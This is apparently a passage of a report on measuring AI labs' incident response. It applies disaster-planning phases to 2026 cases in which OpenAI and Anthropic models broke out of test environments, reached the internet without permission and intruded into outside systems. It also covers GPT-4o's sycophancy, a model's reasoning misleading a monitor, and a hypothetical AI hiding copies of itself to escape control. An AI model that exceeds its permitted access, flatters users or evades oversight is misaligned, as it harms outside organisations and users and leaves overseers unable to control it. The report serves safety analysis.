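"Independently checked" can mean that an outsider has checked the lab's account of what happened, or that an outsider has checked that the fix works. An accurate account helps engineers find the right fix, but it doesn't show that they have made one. The first kind of check is more common in the incidents of summer 2026. OpenAI (2026) brought in the security company CrowdStrike to validate its understanding of what the models had done in its own and Hugging Face's networks, and METR and Redwood Research to assess the models' behaviour. Anthropic signed an agreement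 with METR for an eight-week investigation of its own incidents, with access to employees and to transcripts from outside the incident period. The government's tests of Fable's new safeguards are an example of the second kind.

A percentage can also be misleading if its total leaves out relevant cases. By December 2024, 99% of the 766 seafood processing plants that wanted to reopen in the three worst-hit Japanese prefectures had resumed operations. The Reconstruction Agency's total excludes plants whose owners gave up. A lab could raise its completion rate in the same way by dropping the corrective actions it found too difficult, so it should keep them on the list and mark them as abandoned.

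### When nobody can regain control

All these measures assume that someone can still turn the system off and decide when to restart it. Gruetzemacher considers catastrophic events in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and distinguishes those where regaining control would be extremely costly from those where it would be impossible.

For the extremely costly events, Gruetzemacher proposes containment, then "threat neutralization", then recovery. Containment might mean disconnecting data centres or whole networks. Neutralisation means making sure the AI system can't resume its activity once the restrictions end. In one of Gruetzemacher's examples, a system has hidden pieces of itself on consumers' devices, along with a program that reads the news and reassembles the system when governments start to relax. Reconnecting the networks too early would let the system resume its activity.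 Gruetzemacher accepts that recovery could begin while the system is only contained, but expects it to be harder and less likely to succeed.

After an ordinary outage, speed can come first, and a lab can reasonably restart a chatbot with a small chance that a minor fault will return. But a single recurrence of a catastrophic loss of control could do more harm than an early restart would do good, so the lab can't judge a fix by counting recurrences. It makes sense to restart only after outsiders confirm that the threat is gone. Where that confirmation isn't available, Gruetzemacher suggests running systems in a restricted "safe mode" while the checks continue.

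Gruetzemacher thinks the impossible events need no plan for response or recovery. This is true by definition for removing the cause, since no one could stop the system, but it is less clear for the other two kinds of recovery. Gruetzemacher notes that such events would vary in severity and would not always end in extinction or catastrophe. Survivors might still need to restore food supplies or treat the injured, and stockpiles and local plans made in advance could help them. But they could keep what they rebuilt only as long as the AI system didn't interfere, so a target such as restoring 90% of service within a month would mean little.

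The people in charge may also be unable to tell which kind of event they are facing. If they wrongly conclude that control is lost for good, they give up a possible recovery. They might also shut down power grids in the mistaken belief that they can regain control, causing enormous harm for nothing. A plan for costly events would therefore need to cover uncertain cases too and give some guidance on when to stop escalating.

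The useful work on events that would be impossible to reverse comes beforehand. Gruetzemacher wants to make as many of them as possible extremely costly to reverse instead. Robots could be designed to stop working unless hardware under human control regularly renewed their authorisation, and power stations could have physical off switches that no cyberattack can bypass. Disaster planners would call these measures mitigation.

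## What do the metrics show when applied to real incidents?

Two incidents at OpenAI are a useful test of the phase metrics because one happened inside the company and the other in public. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally broke into Hugging Face. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users. Neither company's account uses the disaster planners' phases, so sorting the events by phase is an illustration.

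### The timeline at both companies

The times below are in UTC and come mostly from the technical report that OpenAI published in August. "Agents" are copies of OpenAI's models working on training or test tasks.

| Date (2026) | At OpenAI | At Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | Agents reach the internet without permission. Around this time, an internal team sees such access | |
| June 27 | A security tool raises an alert, and on-call staff let the test run continue | |
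| July 5 | After agents overload an internal service, OpenAI opens a security incident | |
| July 7 | Cybersecurity tests resume | |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again | |
| July 11–13 | | Agents break into production systems, and Hugging Face ends the intrusion |
| July 16 | | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing whose models were behind it |
| July 17 | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected its data | |
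| July 19 | A new alert leads staff to start stopping the tests | |
| July 20 | OpenAI links its models to the intrusion and informs Hugging Face | |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its role | |
| August 26 | OpenAI publishes its full report | |

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They reached little customer content. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's finding that the agents accessed five customer datasets, apparently connected with the test they were trying to pass. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that about 700 agents took part.

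### Eight days or 54

OpenAI's detection time depends on when the incident started and on what the company had to recognise. At least four starting points are defensible:

| Start | Days until OpenAI opened an incident (July 5) | Days until the second alert (July 19) | Days until OpenAI made the link (July 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 26, 18:24: first internet access of this kind | 40 | 54 | about 55 |
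| June 26, 20:15: agents gain administrator control of an internal service | 9 | 23 | about 24 |
| July 8, 00:06: agents regain internet access | – | 11.5 | 12 to 13 |
| July 11, 04:38: first leak of Hugging Face's internal data | – | 8 | about 9 |

OpenAI took 54 days, counting from May 26, if an incident includes any breach of a safety limit, and eight days if only harm to outsiders counts. The two periods are hard to separate because OpenAI reports that the model mainly responsible for the later break-in trained during the weeks when agents had unintended internet access and an improvised message board. OpenAI could still object that the May access happened during other work, and that it has found no evidence connecting some of the May 26 activity with the break-in. A lab in this position should publish both figures and explain what each one measures.

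The eight-day figure also makes OpenAI look better than it should. The July 19 alert came from an attack on OpenAI's own systems, and the company says that attack played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face. Investigators connected the agents to the break-in a day later, partly because Hugging Face had already detected it. They had found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and when they contacted Hugging Face, they learned that it had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to the intrusion.

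Hugging Face was much faster than OpenAI, whose alert came almost six days after the intrusion had ended. The last recorded action was at 14:14 on July 13, after the security team had cut network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). Detection and containment therefore took about 58 hours in total from the first leak. Hugging Face wrote on Thursday, July 16, that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". If that means Monday, July 13, detection took between 43 and 58 hours.

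Hugging Face had one advantage in this comparison because the damage was on its own systems, but OpenAI was running the agents and had records of their reasoning and actions.

Even 58 hours was too slow to prevent serious harm. The agents went from a single server to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. CyberScoop reported the view that Hugging Face's detection worked but came too late to stop the loss. noze reports that several of Hugging Face's security tools produced signals during the attack, but that the company did not connect them or raise their severity.

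Much of the attack took place over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day. OpenAI's alerts on June 27, July 5 and July 19 also fell on weekends. Three alerts are too few to show that weekends slowed the response, but they are a good reason to hold drills on a Sunday.

### The tests without a monitor

The clearest failure in the mitigation phase was incomplete monitoring coverage. Before the incident, OpenAI used monitors to read models' reasoning in many of its most advanced training runs and most internal coding work, but not in the tests that led to the break-in. In the hypothetical lab from the mitigation section, removing the monitor would raise the chance from 8.6% to 20% that nothing stops an internal agent's bad action.

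OpenAI had deliberately switched off some other safeguards because the tests were meant to measure the most the models could do in a cyberattack, and a filter that blocked dangerous requests would have distorted the results. This is a reasonable argument for removing the filter, but it doesn't apply to a monitor that only raises alerts. OpenAI explains that it had concentrated its monitoring on coding work rather than research.

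A single company-wide coverage figure would not have shown this gap. The tests may have been a small share of all internal use, but they used highly capable models with reduced safeguards. A lab should therefore report coverage separately for workloads where it has removed other protections, and extend monitoring to those workloads first.

Another warning sign before the tests began was that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. The test's creators had also suggested that some might be impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on their message board. A lab could record what share of a test's tasks have a known solution and remove those that don't, or give agents a safe way to stop. In disaster planning terms, either step would reduce the hazard rather than strengthen the barrier around it.

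OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. If the breach is dated from the first leak, the page would have come by 04:38 on July 10, at least nine days before the alert on July 19.

The estimate is plausible but rather favourable. OpenAI improved its monitors' ability to spot this kind of behaviour after studying the incident, so testing them on the same incident is weak evidence of how they would handle an unfamiliar one. The estimate also covers only when staff would have been paged. They might not have stopped the tests at that point, since in June staff received an alert and let the agents continue.

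### An alert that changed nothing

The June 27 alert worked as detection. Responders traced the suspicious activity to the right test and found that agents were using an internal service as a message board and as a way to move through the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI opened a security incident eight days later, after the agents' activity had disabled the service.

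Triage time, the interval from the first signal to recognition, shows this failure better than detection time does. It was eight days if the first signal was the June alert, and about 40 days if it was the internal team's observation in late May. A better monitor would not have shortened either interval by much, because people at OpenAI had already seen the behaviour. They needed a rule for when to escalate it and a person responsible for deciding.

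OpenAI's two August publications differ slightly on how serious this was. OpenAI wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the accompanying blog post that they "should have", which is closer to admitting a mistake. The blog post also lists weaknesses in escalation among the causes of the incident.

For weeks, outsiders could not calculate triage time. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) is a careful chronology based on a talk OpenAI gave on August 5. It includes the internet access in May and the service failure in July, but omits the internal team's observation and the June alert. A reader could have calculated that detection took 54 days and blamed the monitors for nearly all of that delay.

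The outside review can't settle the matter either. Forlini reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of July 7 to 13. The decisions in May and June and the responses of July 5 and July 19 fall outside that period, so the public account of them comes mainly from OpenAI. To assess a lab's response, a reviewer needs to be able to examine the period before the lab knew it had an incident.

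On July 19, staff began stopping the tests five and a half hours after the alert. At 14:43, two hours and 40 minutes after the alert, the agents were reading 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from OpenAI's own storage. Under the 30-minute rule that OpenAI adopted later, staff would probably have paused the tests before then. On July 11, a 30-minute response would have been too slow, because agents were sharing Hugging Face's production credentials with one another 26 minutes after the first leak.

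The date of full containment is also debatable. OpenAI blocked the test from running on July 20, and by July 23 it had reported shutting down all work with the model family responsible. On July 29 it found and stopped one more version that was still in light use. If the slowest channel sets the containment time, as in the example of the partner's copy, containment took OpenAI ten days. The extra version may have been harmless, but because staff had missed it, they had not yet shown that they could stop every running model.

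Notification time also has to be measured separately for each affected party. Hugging Face learned that the intruder was an OpenAI system about nine days after the first leak. It had already been dealing with the intrusion for a week, so the notice mainly identified who was responsible and helped it check its findings. Other affected people had more to learn from being notified. The agents also used four accounts on four other online services, and on July 28 OpenAI said it was continuing to notify the services' owners. It gave no dates, so outsiders can't calculate how long those owners waited or tell whether the account holders were notified at all.

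### Safeguards that blocked the defenders

During its response, Hugging Face tried to use leading commercial AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions. This required submitting large numbers of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards unexpectedly blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, according to noze.

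The team switched to GLM-5.2, a model with openly released weights, and ran it on Hugging Face's own computers. Running it there also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Hugging Face says the AI-assisted analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and it recommends that defenders choose and test such a model before an incident.

A company that might be attacked can easily check this part of its preparedness by asking whether its responders have a model that will analyse a realistic attack log, and whether they have tried it. For an AI developer, a safeguard's ordinary false-alarm rate can hide the harm to responders, because a filter might block very few harmless requests overall and still block nearly all requests from people investigating an attack. Developers could test for this by including real incident-response work in their evaluations and timing how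 long a verified responder waits for an exemption.

Hugging Face does not see the episode as an argument against safeguards. Loosening them for everyone would also help attackers, so approved access for responders seems the better remedy. By July 21, OpenAI had brought Hugging Face into its programme for giving trusted defenders such access, though this would have been more useful a week earlier.

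### A restart that lasted about a day

The events of July 5 to 8 look like a success or a failure depending on which kind of recovery one measures. OpenAI opened the security incident at 19:50 on July 5. A rebuilt version of the damaged service was online by 01:16 the next morning, less than five and a half hours later, which is an excellent time for restoring service.

Tests resumed on July 7, and at 00:06 on July 8 agents were on the internet again. Before the restart, staff had repaired the service, removed exposed credentials and blocked the known route to administrator control, but they had not removed the underlying cause. OpenAI did not yet understand what the message board and the unintended internet access meant for its ability to contain its models.

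A requirement to name the cause before restarting might have prevented this. OpenAI could have asked whether staff knew of every recent case in which a test agent had reached the internet, and whether they had shown that it couldn't happen again. The team that had seen such access in May might then have come forward. Even without that check, monitoring for internet access after the restart would have revealed the recurrence within about a day, instead of the eleven and a half days OpenAI took to notice that something was wrong.

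OpenAI was far more cautious the second time. It stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible, paused some training of models intended for release, and resumed workloads one at a time. On August 26, 37 days after it made the link to Hugging Face, its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. It also promised clearer rules on who can approve a restart.

In its own recovery, Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected servers and replaced credentials. noze reports that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the exposed secrets that a fuller analysis later recovered. A company that replaced only the secrets found by the simple search could report 100% completion while three-quarters of those in the fuller analysis still worked. Hugging Face reduced this risk by replacing credentials more widely as a precaution.

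Repair of harm is the hardest part to score. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to release details about the attack and provide $100 million worth of computing resources to build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI helped with the investigation and has published a detailed report. It did not mention the $100 million or put a figure on Hugging Face's losses in either of its August accounts, so there is no total to measure compensation against.

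### A fault that users could see

The ChatGPT incident was shorter and much more visible. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind the chatbot, on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it on April 28, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. Users had an earlier version back by April 29, so detection and containment together took about four days.

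Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025) recounts that users quickly noticed the model's exaggerated flattery. OpenAI did not have this kind of help in the Hugging Face case.

Complaints are a poor way to detect the most dangerous cases of sycophancy. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger, which it supplied. A tester would recognise this answer as a fault, but a person who really had the disorder might have welcomed it and never complained.

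In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, its first account of the incident, published on April 29, OpenAI explains that it gave too much weight to short-term feedback when shaping the model. Such feedback includes the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. If people reward flattery with a thumbs-up, the ratings that helped produce the fault will also make the faulty model look good after release. If a lab relied on these ratings for both training and monitoring, the two safeguards would fail together.

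OpenAI's view of the update's severity changed within days. On April 29, it described the update as overly flattering or agreeable. On May 2, it added that the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, and it named mental health among the safety concerns. The first description suggests a disappointing product, while the second could describe an AI incident or at least a near miss. The delay in recognising the severity did little damage here because OpenAI had already withdrawn the update. But if a company responds faster to more severe incidents, underestimating the severity could leave a harmful model in use for longer.

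Rolling GPT-4o back to the previous version made sense because the update had introduced the fault. This ended the immediate problem but didn't remove the cause, and on April 29 OpenAI was still testing fixes and revising how it used feedback. The rollback also didn't help anyone who had already acted on the model's advice. A recovery score based on restoring the old version would be perfect after four days, even if some users were still living with the consequences.

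### What the phases add to a post-mortem

When events are sorted by disaster phase, the repair and restart of July 5 to 7 are a complete response followed by a failed recovery, and that failure partly caused the break-in. OpenAI's technical report, like an ordinary post-mortem, recounts events in order, looks for causes and lists improvements. It is detailed, but it makes the repair and restart look like background because it puts everything before July 8 under "Relevant Activity Prior to Incident".

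The phases also help separate problems that need different remedies. The missing monitor was a gap in mitigation, which OpenAI could close with computing power and engineering. The June alert exposed a gap in preparedness, because staff had the information but no adequate rule for acting on it. Recording a result for each kind of recovery also shows when a lab has nothing to report about repairing harm.

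A careful reader can find most of this without dividing the incident into phases. On the day OpenAI published its report, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* led with the missed signals, and OpenAI itself acknowledged weaknesses in escalation. The phases are more useful as a checklist, because they make it harder to leave out an awkward interval.

The phases overlapped as much as they had in Lancaster after the tornado. On July 5 and 6, OpenAI's staff revoked credentials (response), rebuilt a service (recovery) and blocked a route that future attacks could use (mitigation). On July 17, OpenAI approached Hugging Face as a possible victim of the same incident. On July 20, Hugging Face was well into its recovery while OpenAI was still trying to contain the models.

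The agents' early misconduct was both an incident and part of the training for the next model under test, an overlap with no equivalent in a flood. OpenAI found that training had rewarded some of the models for probing their surroundings and communicating through unapproved channels, which probably made them more likely to do so again. Rebuilding the damaged service did not change the model under test. OpenAI stopped training and using that model, and others derived from it, on July 25. Had it done so on July 5, the decision would have been part of recovery and would probably have done more than the rebuilt service to prevent the break-in.

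## How far can phase metrics be trusted?

There are enough dates from the Hugging Face break-in to time almost every stage of OpenAI's response. If OpenAI handles another incident next year in half the time, its reforms may have worked, or the second incident may have been easier. Software companies have faced this problem for years, because many track the average length of their outages. They also have far more outages than AI developers have known safety incidents.

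### Few incidents, very different lengths

The usual average is mean time to recovery, or MTTR. Davidovič (2021), in *Incident Metrics in SRE*, tested it with simulations at Google and concluded that it is poorly suited to making decisions or following trends. As Nash (2022) explains in *Rethinking Reliability*, Davidovič split each set of real incidents from Google and other companies into two groups and shortened the incidents in one of them. That group should then have had the shorter average, but over many repetitions it had the longer one about a third of the time. Nash found the same with about 7,000 incidents from nine or ten companies.

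Most incidents are short and a few are extremely long, so one long incident can outweigh a real improvement in all the others. A common model is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the durations form a bell curve. If the standard deviation of those logarithms, σ, is 1.5 and the median incident lasts two hours, about two-thirds of incidents last between 27 minutes and nine hours.

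Now suppose a lab halves its median. It wants an 80% chance of detecting the change, using a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed. The number of incidents it needs in each period is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / (ln 2)²

This gives about 74 incidents each before and after the change, or 33 each if σ is 1.0. Detecting a 10% improvement would take about 3,200 in each period at the larger σ. This fits Nash's account in *Comparing Apples and Volkswagens*, where only a company with thousands of incidents came close to detecting a 10% improvement, and even its results were sometimes wrong. Comparing ordinary averages would take even more incidents, because the formula compares logarithms.

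The three companies in Davidovič's data had 103, 173 and 609 incidents in 2019, according to figures that Nash reproduces. AI developers can collect similar numbers for ordinary outages. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) classifies 156 high-severity failures in large services that run language models, enough for two periods of 78. Known safety incidents are much rarer. With five in each period and σ at 1.5, a lab that had halved its typical incident duration would have roughly a 10% chance of detecting the improvement and a 23% chance of seeing incidents appear to take longer.

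People readily see trends in such numbers. In *MTTR*, lorin (2024) simulated 25 incidents a month, all drawn from a single unchanging distribution with an average of 15 minutes. The monthly average stayed below five minutes for two months, rose to about 12, fell steadily until the eighth month and rose sharply in the twelfth. A manager could have found an explanation for each change, though all of them were random. The simulation used a power law, which produces extreme values even more often than a lognormal distribution. lorin believes real incidents follow a power law but offers no supporting data.

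Incident counts have the same weakness. A lab can have four serious incidents one year and one the next without having become any safer. If the underlying rate stays the same, five incidents will split at least this unevenly between two years 37.5% of the time. *Measuring Reliability* (Davidovič, 2022) gives a similar example of a company with 200 reliability targets, each with a one in 24 chance of being missed in any month. The company could miss three in one month and 13 in another without any change in its reliability.

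Reporting the median or leaving out the longest incidents gives little weight to the incidents that people mostly experience, as Brooker (2026) points out in *Meet Alice. Alice is impatient*. For example, a service might have a median outage of 30 minutes and an average of just over an hour, with the worst 1% lasting ten hours or more. Long outages affect more customers, so the average affected customer is in an outage that lasts about six hours in total. Brooker calls this the customers' recovery time, but the article's formula measures how long they still have to wait, which is about three hours.

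Duration is also a poor guide to harm. Nash found no correlation between an incident's length and its severity across about 7,000 incidents, apart from tiny effects at two companies. One company's figures for a quarter looked terrible because of a 116-hour incident that consisted of updating logs. The severity grades came from the companies' own status pages, so they may be unreliable too. Even so, a lab shouldn't assume that halving its containment time will halve the damage.

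Engineers still use MTTR. On a Google podcast (2026), two engineers complained that it had reappeared in a conference keynote years after Davidovič "killed it".

The best argument for timing incidents is that very large improvements show up even in small samples. If a lab cut its typical detection time to a tenth, about eight incidents in each period would be enough to show the change at the wider spread. Detection in the July 2026 case took days or weeks, so a tenfold improvement is possible. A lab can also time only the stage it has changed, which will usually vary less than the whole incident. It can learn from a single failure without statistics, as the dismissed June alert was enough to show that OpenAI's escalation rules were weak. With so few cases, a lab should publish every duration beside an estimate of the harm and leave out the average.

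### Incidents that nobody has found

A lab can calculate detection time only for incidents it has detected. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic searched its own records for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes this search, which covered 141,006 old test runs. It began on July 23 and had found three incidents by the next day. A fourth emerged in August.

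All four happened in cybersecurity exercises built by the same outside partner. Anthropic had told its Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

| Model | What it did outside the exercise | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of its data | July |
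| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's systems | July |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped on concluding that it was real | July |
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | August |

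The earliest of the first three dated from April, so it had gone unnoticed for 12 to 16 weeks. The fourth dated from January and took at least six months to find. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach in July had not noticed anything either. If Anthropic had published a report of its detection times for such incidents on July 22, the report would have been empty, and a reader might have mistaken that for a good record.

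The first search missed the January incident because the AI agent used to find relevant transcripts overlooked a set of them. Staff came across the missing transcripts while assembling material for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This second search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

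Undetected incidents may also differ from detected ones. Anthropic tested new monitors, which read a model's reasoning after the event, on the first three incidents. The monitors caught two but missed the one involving Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers the most worrying for what it reveals about the model's behaviour. The model had repeatedly claimed in its reasoning that nothing around it was real, and the monitor accepted these claims as true. A lab that relied on such a monitor would know less about incidents in which a model's reasoning was misleading.

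Late discovery also makes recent performance look too good. Suppose a lab finds half its incidents within a week and the other half after six months. Every December incident in a report published on December 31 will have a short detection time, because the lab won't have found the slower half yet. Epidemiologists and engineers call data cut off this way truncated or censored. The lab can partly correct for it by grouping incidents by the month they started and revising the old figures each year. It should also say how far back it has searched and by what method.

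Two independent searches can give a rough estimate of how many incidents remain unfound. If one finds eight and the other six, with four in common, the estimated total is 8 × 6 / 4 = 12. Together they have found ten different incidents, so about two are still missing. Anthropic's searches found three and four incidents, with three in common, so the formula gives a total of four and none missing. But these searches were not independent, because both used AI to look for suspicious transcripts and Anthropic designed the second knowing what the first had missed. METR's independent investigation should provide a better check.

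Another party may find incidents that a lab can't find through its own search. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* mentions a separate incident that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on August 4. During the Institute's tests, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet, which the testers had deliberately let it access.

### Good scores, poor outcomes

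Because real incidents are rare and hard to find, an evaluator might score a lab's plans instead. The best-known test of that idea comes from public health. The Global Health Security (GHS) Index was published in October 2019, weeks before COVID-19 appeared. It scored 195 countries on their readiness for an epidemic, using 140 questions about matters such as surveillance, response plans and the health system. The United States came first with 83.5 out of 100, against an average of 40.2.

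*The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues, 2020) covers the 26 countries that had found cases imported from China by February 20, 2020. Countries in the top band for preparedness took a median of 26 days from December 31 to find their first case, compared with 27 days for the bottom band, which had only two countries. The number of infected travellers likely to arrive from China explained most of the variation in detection times, and the preparedness scores added almost nothing to that explanation.

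The results for deaths looked worse. Countries with higher scores tended to report more deaths per person, although the correlation was weak (0.31). By July 2020, the share of a country's population aged 65 and over strongly predicted its death rate, but the index did not. According to *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, the index failed most published tests against the pandemic.

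Its defenders argue that those tests came too early and used bad data. In *The Global Health Security Index*, Goldschmidt (2022) tracked the correlation between score and death rate in major European Union countries and the United Kingdom. It was 0.52 early in the pandemic, had disappeared by the end of 2020, and was −0.55 by July 2021, so higher-scoring countries then tended to have lower death rates.

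*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* reports that better-prepared countries counted more of their deaths. With income held constant, a higher preparedness score was associated with slightly more reported deaths after 300 days. Correcting for uncounted deaths removed that association, and correcting for age as well reversed it. Each 10% increase in the score was then associated with about 10% fewer deaths, although the margin of error ran from no effect to nearly 20% fewer. Preparedness had made these countries look worse by helping them count their deaths, much as Anthropic's search made its record look worse.

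Even so, the index may mostly measure wealth. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, compared all deaths in 59 countries with the number expected from earlier years, which avoided the problem of uncounted COVID-19 deaths. Countries with higher scores tended to have lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. But advanced economies scored 57.9 on average and emerging ones 47.4, and when Jang and colleagues analysed the two groups separately, the association mostly lost statistical significance. They also used the 2021 edition of the index, so the study does not cleanly test whether scores from before a disaster predict its outcomes. Of the six categories, only early detection and the general risk environment were significantly associated with lower mortality in 2021.

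Plans may still be useful, since a country with a poor outcome might have done even worse without one. But this evidence is a good reason not to read a high score as a forecast. Governments now receive similar scores for AI. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November by the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, assesses 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information up to August 31. It found that fewer than 30% of the countries (at most seven) had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. It also found marked gaps in emergency response, reviews after incidents and cross-border exercises.

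The World Internet Conference warns against treating the results as a ranking. The results are useful for identifying missing arrangements, because a country without a way to report incidents can't learn from reports. They are much weaker evidence of how a country would perform. A government that has published a plan but never used it could score higher than one that regularly rehearses a confidential plan. If somebody later compares readiness with recorded AI incidents, the best-prepared countries may again look worst, because they will be the ones keeping records.

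### When a measure becomes a target

People change their behaviour when somebody judges them by a number. GitLab's *Incident Metrics* sets a target of less than 30 minutes for the software company's average time to mitigate an incident. Suppose an AI developer adopted the same target for containment and measured the time from when staff declared an incident. A monitor raises an alert at 1 p.m., and staff contain the problem at 5 p.m. If they declare an incident at 1:15, they miss the target by more than three hours, but if they investigate informally first and declare it at 4:40, their recorded time is 20 minutes and they meet the target.

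Staff could also improve the average by declaring more incidents. If a lab with one ten-hour incident declares nine trivial ones of six minutes each, its average falls from ten hours to about 65 minutes. Staff could also grade an awkward case as minor to keep it out of the figures for serious incidents.

More worryingly, detection targets discourage people from looking for incidents. Anthropic had no incidents on record until its review found four, at least two of which had gone unnoticed for months. A manager whose bonus depended on short detection times would have had a reason not to order the review.

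These are inferences from incentives, and the public accounts of the 2026 incidents contain no evidence that a lab delayed a declaration to improve a figure. Still, the precautions take little effort. A lab can start the clock at the first signal and have someone outside the response team set the times from logs. It can report separately any incidents it finds by searching old records, and give staff a target for how much of the record they search. GitLab aims to detect more than 80% of its serious incidents itself, which encourages staff to look for them. That measure needs a time limit for detection, because Anthropic found all four of its incidents itself and would have scored 100% however long it took.

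Nash would replace MTTR with measures of how people work and learn, such as how many teams an incident involved, how many people attended the review, and how many near misses there were per incident. A lab would learn more from these about why a response was slow. But a manager can raise attendance by making it compulsory, and Nash concedes that deciding what counts as a near miss may be as hard as measuring MTTR.

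### Judging each event separately

Public health agencies can compare response times with a target instead of averaging them. The 7-1-7 target, proposed in 2021, gives them seven days to detect a suspected outbreak after it emerges, one day to notify the responsible authority, and seven more days to complete the early response. *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 metrics*, a study from Cambodia, explains that the early response consists of seven specified actions, including an initial investigation and an epidemiological analysis. Officials can therefore check whether a response has really begun.

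An outbreak either meets each limit or misses it, so one extreme case can't distort the rest, and a miss shows which stage to fix. In *7-1-7*, Mayigane, Vedrasco and Chungong (2023) of the World Health Organization value the target as a quick way to review and correct a response that complements a full after-action review. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* reports that the organisation has since added the target to its work programme.

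The evidence that the rule improves anything is weaker than its popularity suggests. *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* (Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues, 2023) is a retrospective, observational study of the rule's use in five countries. A study of this kind can show that officials are able to apply the rule and where delays occur. Showing that the rule makes countries faster or saves lives would require a comparison with similar places that don't use it.

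For example, Anthropic would miss a seven-day limit for detection in both its January and April incidents. It identified the first three incidents on Friday, July 24, and contacted the affected organisations on Monday, so it would also miss a one-day limit for notifying them. Containment went better, because the company stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it first saw signs of internet access. These separate results are more useful than an average of the three intervals. An AI developer would need tighter limits than a health ministry, since an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face can spread within hours.

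A pass rate is still unreliable when there are few incidents. If a lab meets its limits in three incidents out of four, the 95% confidence interval for its long-run success rate runs from 19% to 99%. The pass rate also leaves out incidents that nobody finds. It is useful as a prompt to investigate each failure, but it shouldn't be used to rank labs.

### Testing the plan itself

Drills avoid both problems, because the organiser knows exactly when the event began and can repeat them as often as the lab will tolerate. With one drill a week, a lab could collect 33 results before a reform and 33 after it in about 15 months. That would be enough to detect a halved response time if drill times had the narrower spread. The drills should be unannounced, since staff who know when to expect an alert will be at their desks. Staff may start to assume that every strange alert is a drill, but a lab can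 reduce this risk by requiring the full response until the organiser ends the drill.

Drill results can also feed an estimate of whether the whole plan would work. In 2008, Brian Jackson of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, proposed measuring "response reliability", the chance that a response system will deliver what its plan promises. Suppose a lab's plan has four steps, all of them essential, with these invented success rates:

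| Step | Chance that it works |
|---|---|
| The person on call answers | 0.95 |
| Someone with authority decides in time | 0.90 |
| The shutdown control works | 0.95 |
| The lab can reach the affected organisation | 0.80 |

If the steps fail independently, the plan works 65% of the time, even though each step works at least 80% of the time. Raising the last step to 95% would raise the plan's success rate to 77%, so the lab should start by improving its contact list. An evaluator who checked only whether the plan covered all four steps would give it a perfect score.

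The estimate depends on the conditions in which the lab tested each step. Success rates measured during working hours would be too high for a Sunday night, when the first two steps might fail together. They would also be too high if three incidents happened at once and all needed the same engineer.

Showing that a complete plan is reliable takes many drills. A plan that works only 74% of the time would still pass ten drills in a row about one time in 20. To be 95% confident that a plan works at least 95% of the time, a lab would need 59 successful drills in a row. At one full drill a month, that would take almost five years, and the staff and the models would have changed long before then. Individual steps can be tested more often. For example, the lab could test the on-call telephone 59 times in two months by ringing it once a day. It would still need some full drills, because a handover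 between two working steps can fail.

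## How do labs' incident processes differ from disaster agencies' operations?

Fire crews also had trouble with handovers, and they developed the Incident Command System (ICS) to manage them. ICS sets out who is in charge, who reports to whom, and how one commander hands over to the next. It has since spread to software companies, and AI developers' on-call teams use similar roles, so labs and disaster agencies organise their responders in much the same way. They differ more in what they control and whom they answer to.

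### A command structure from California's wildfires

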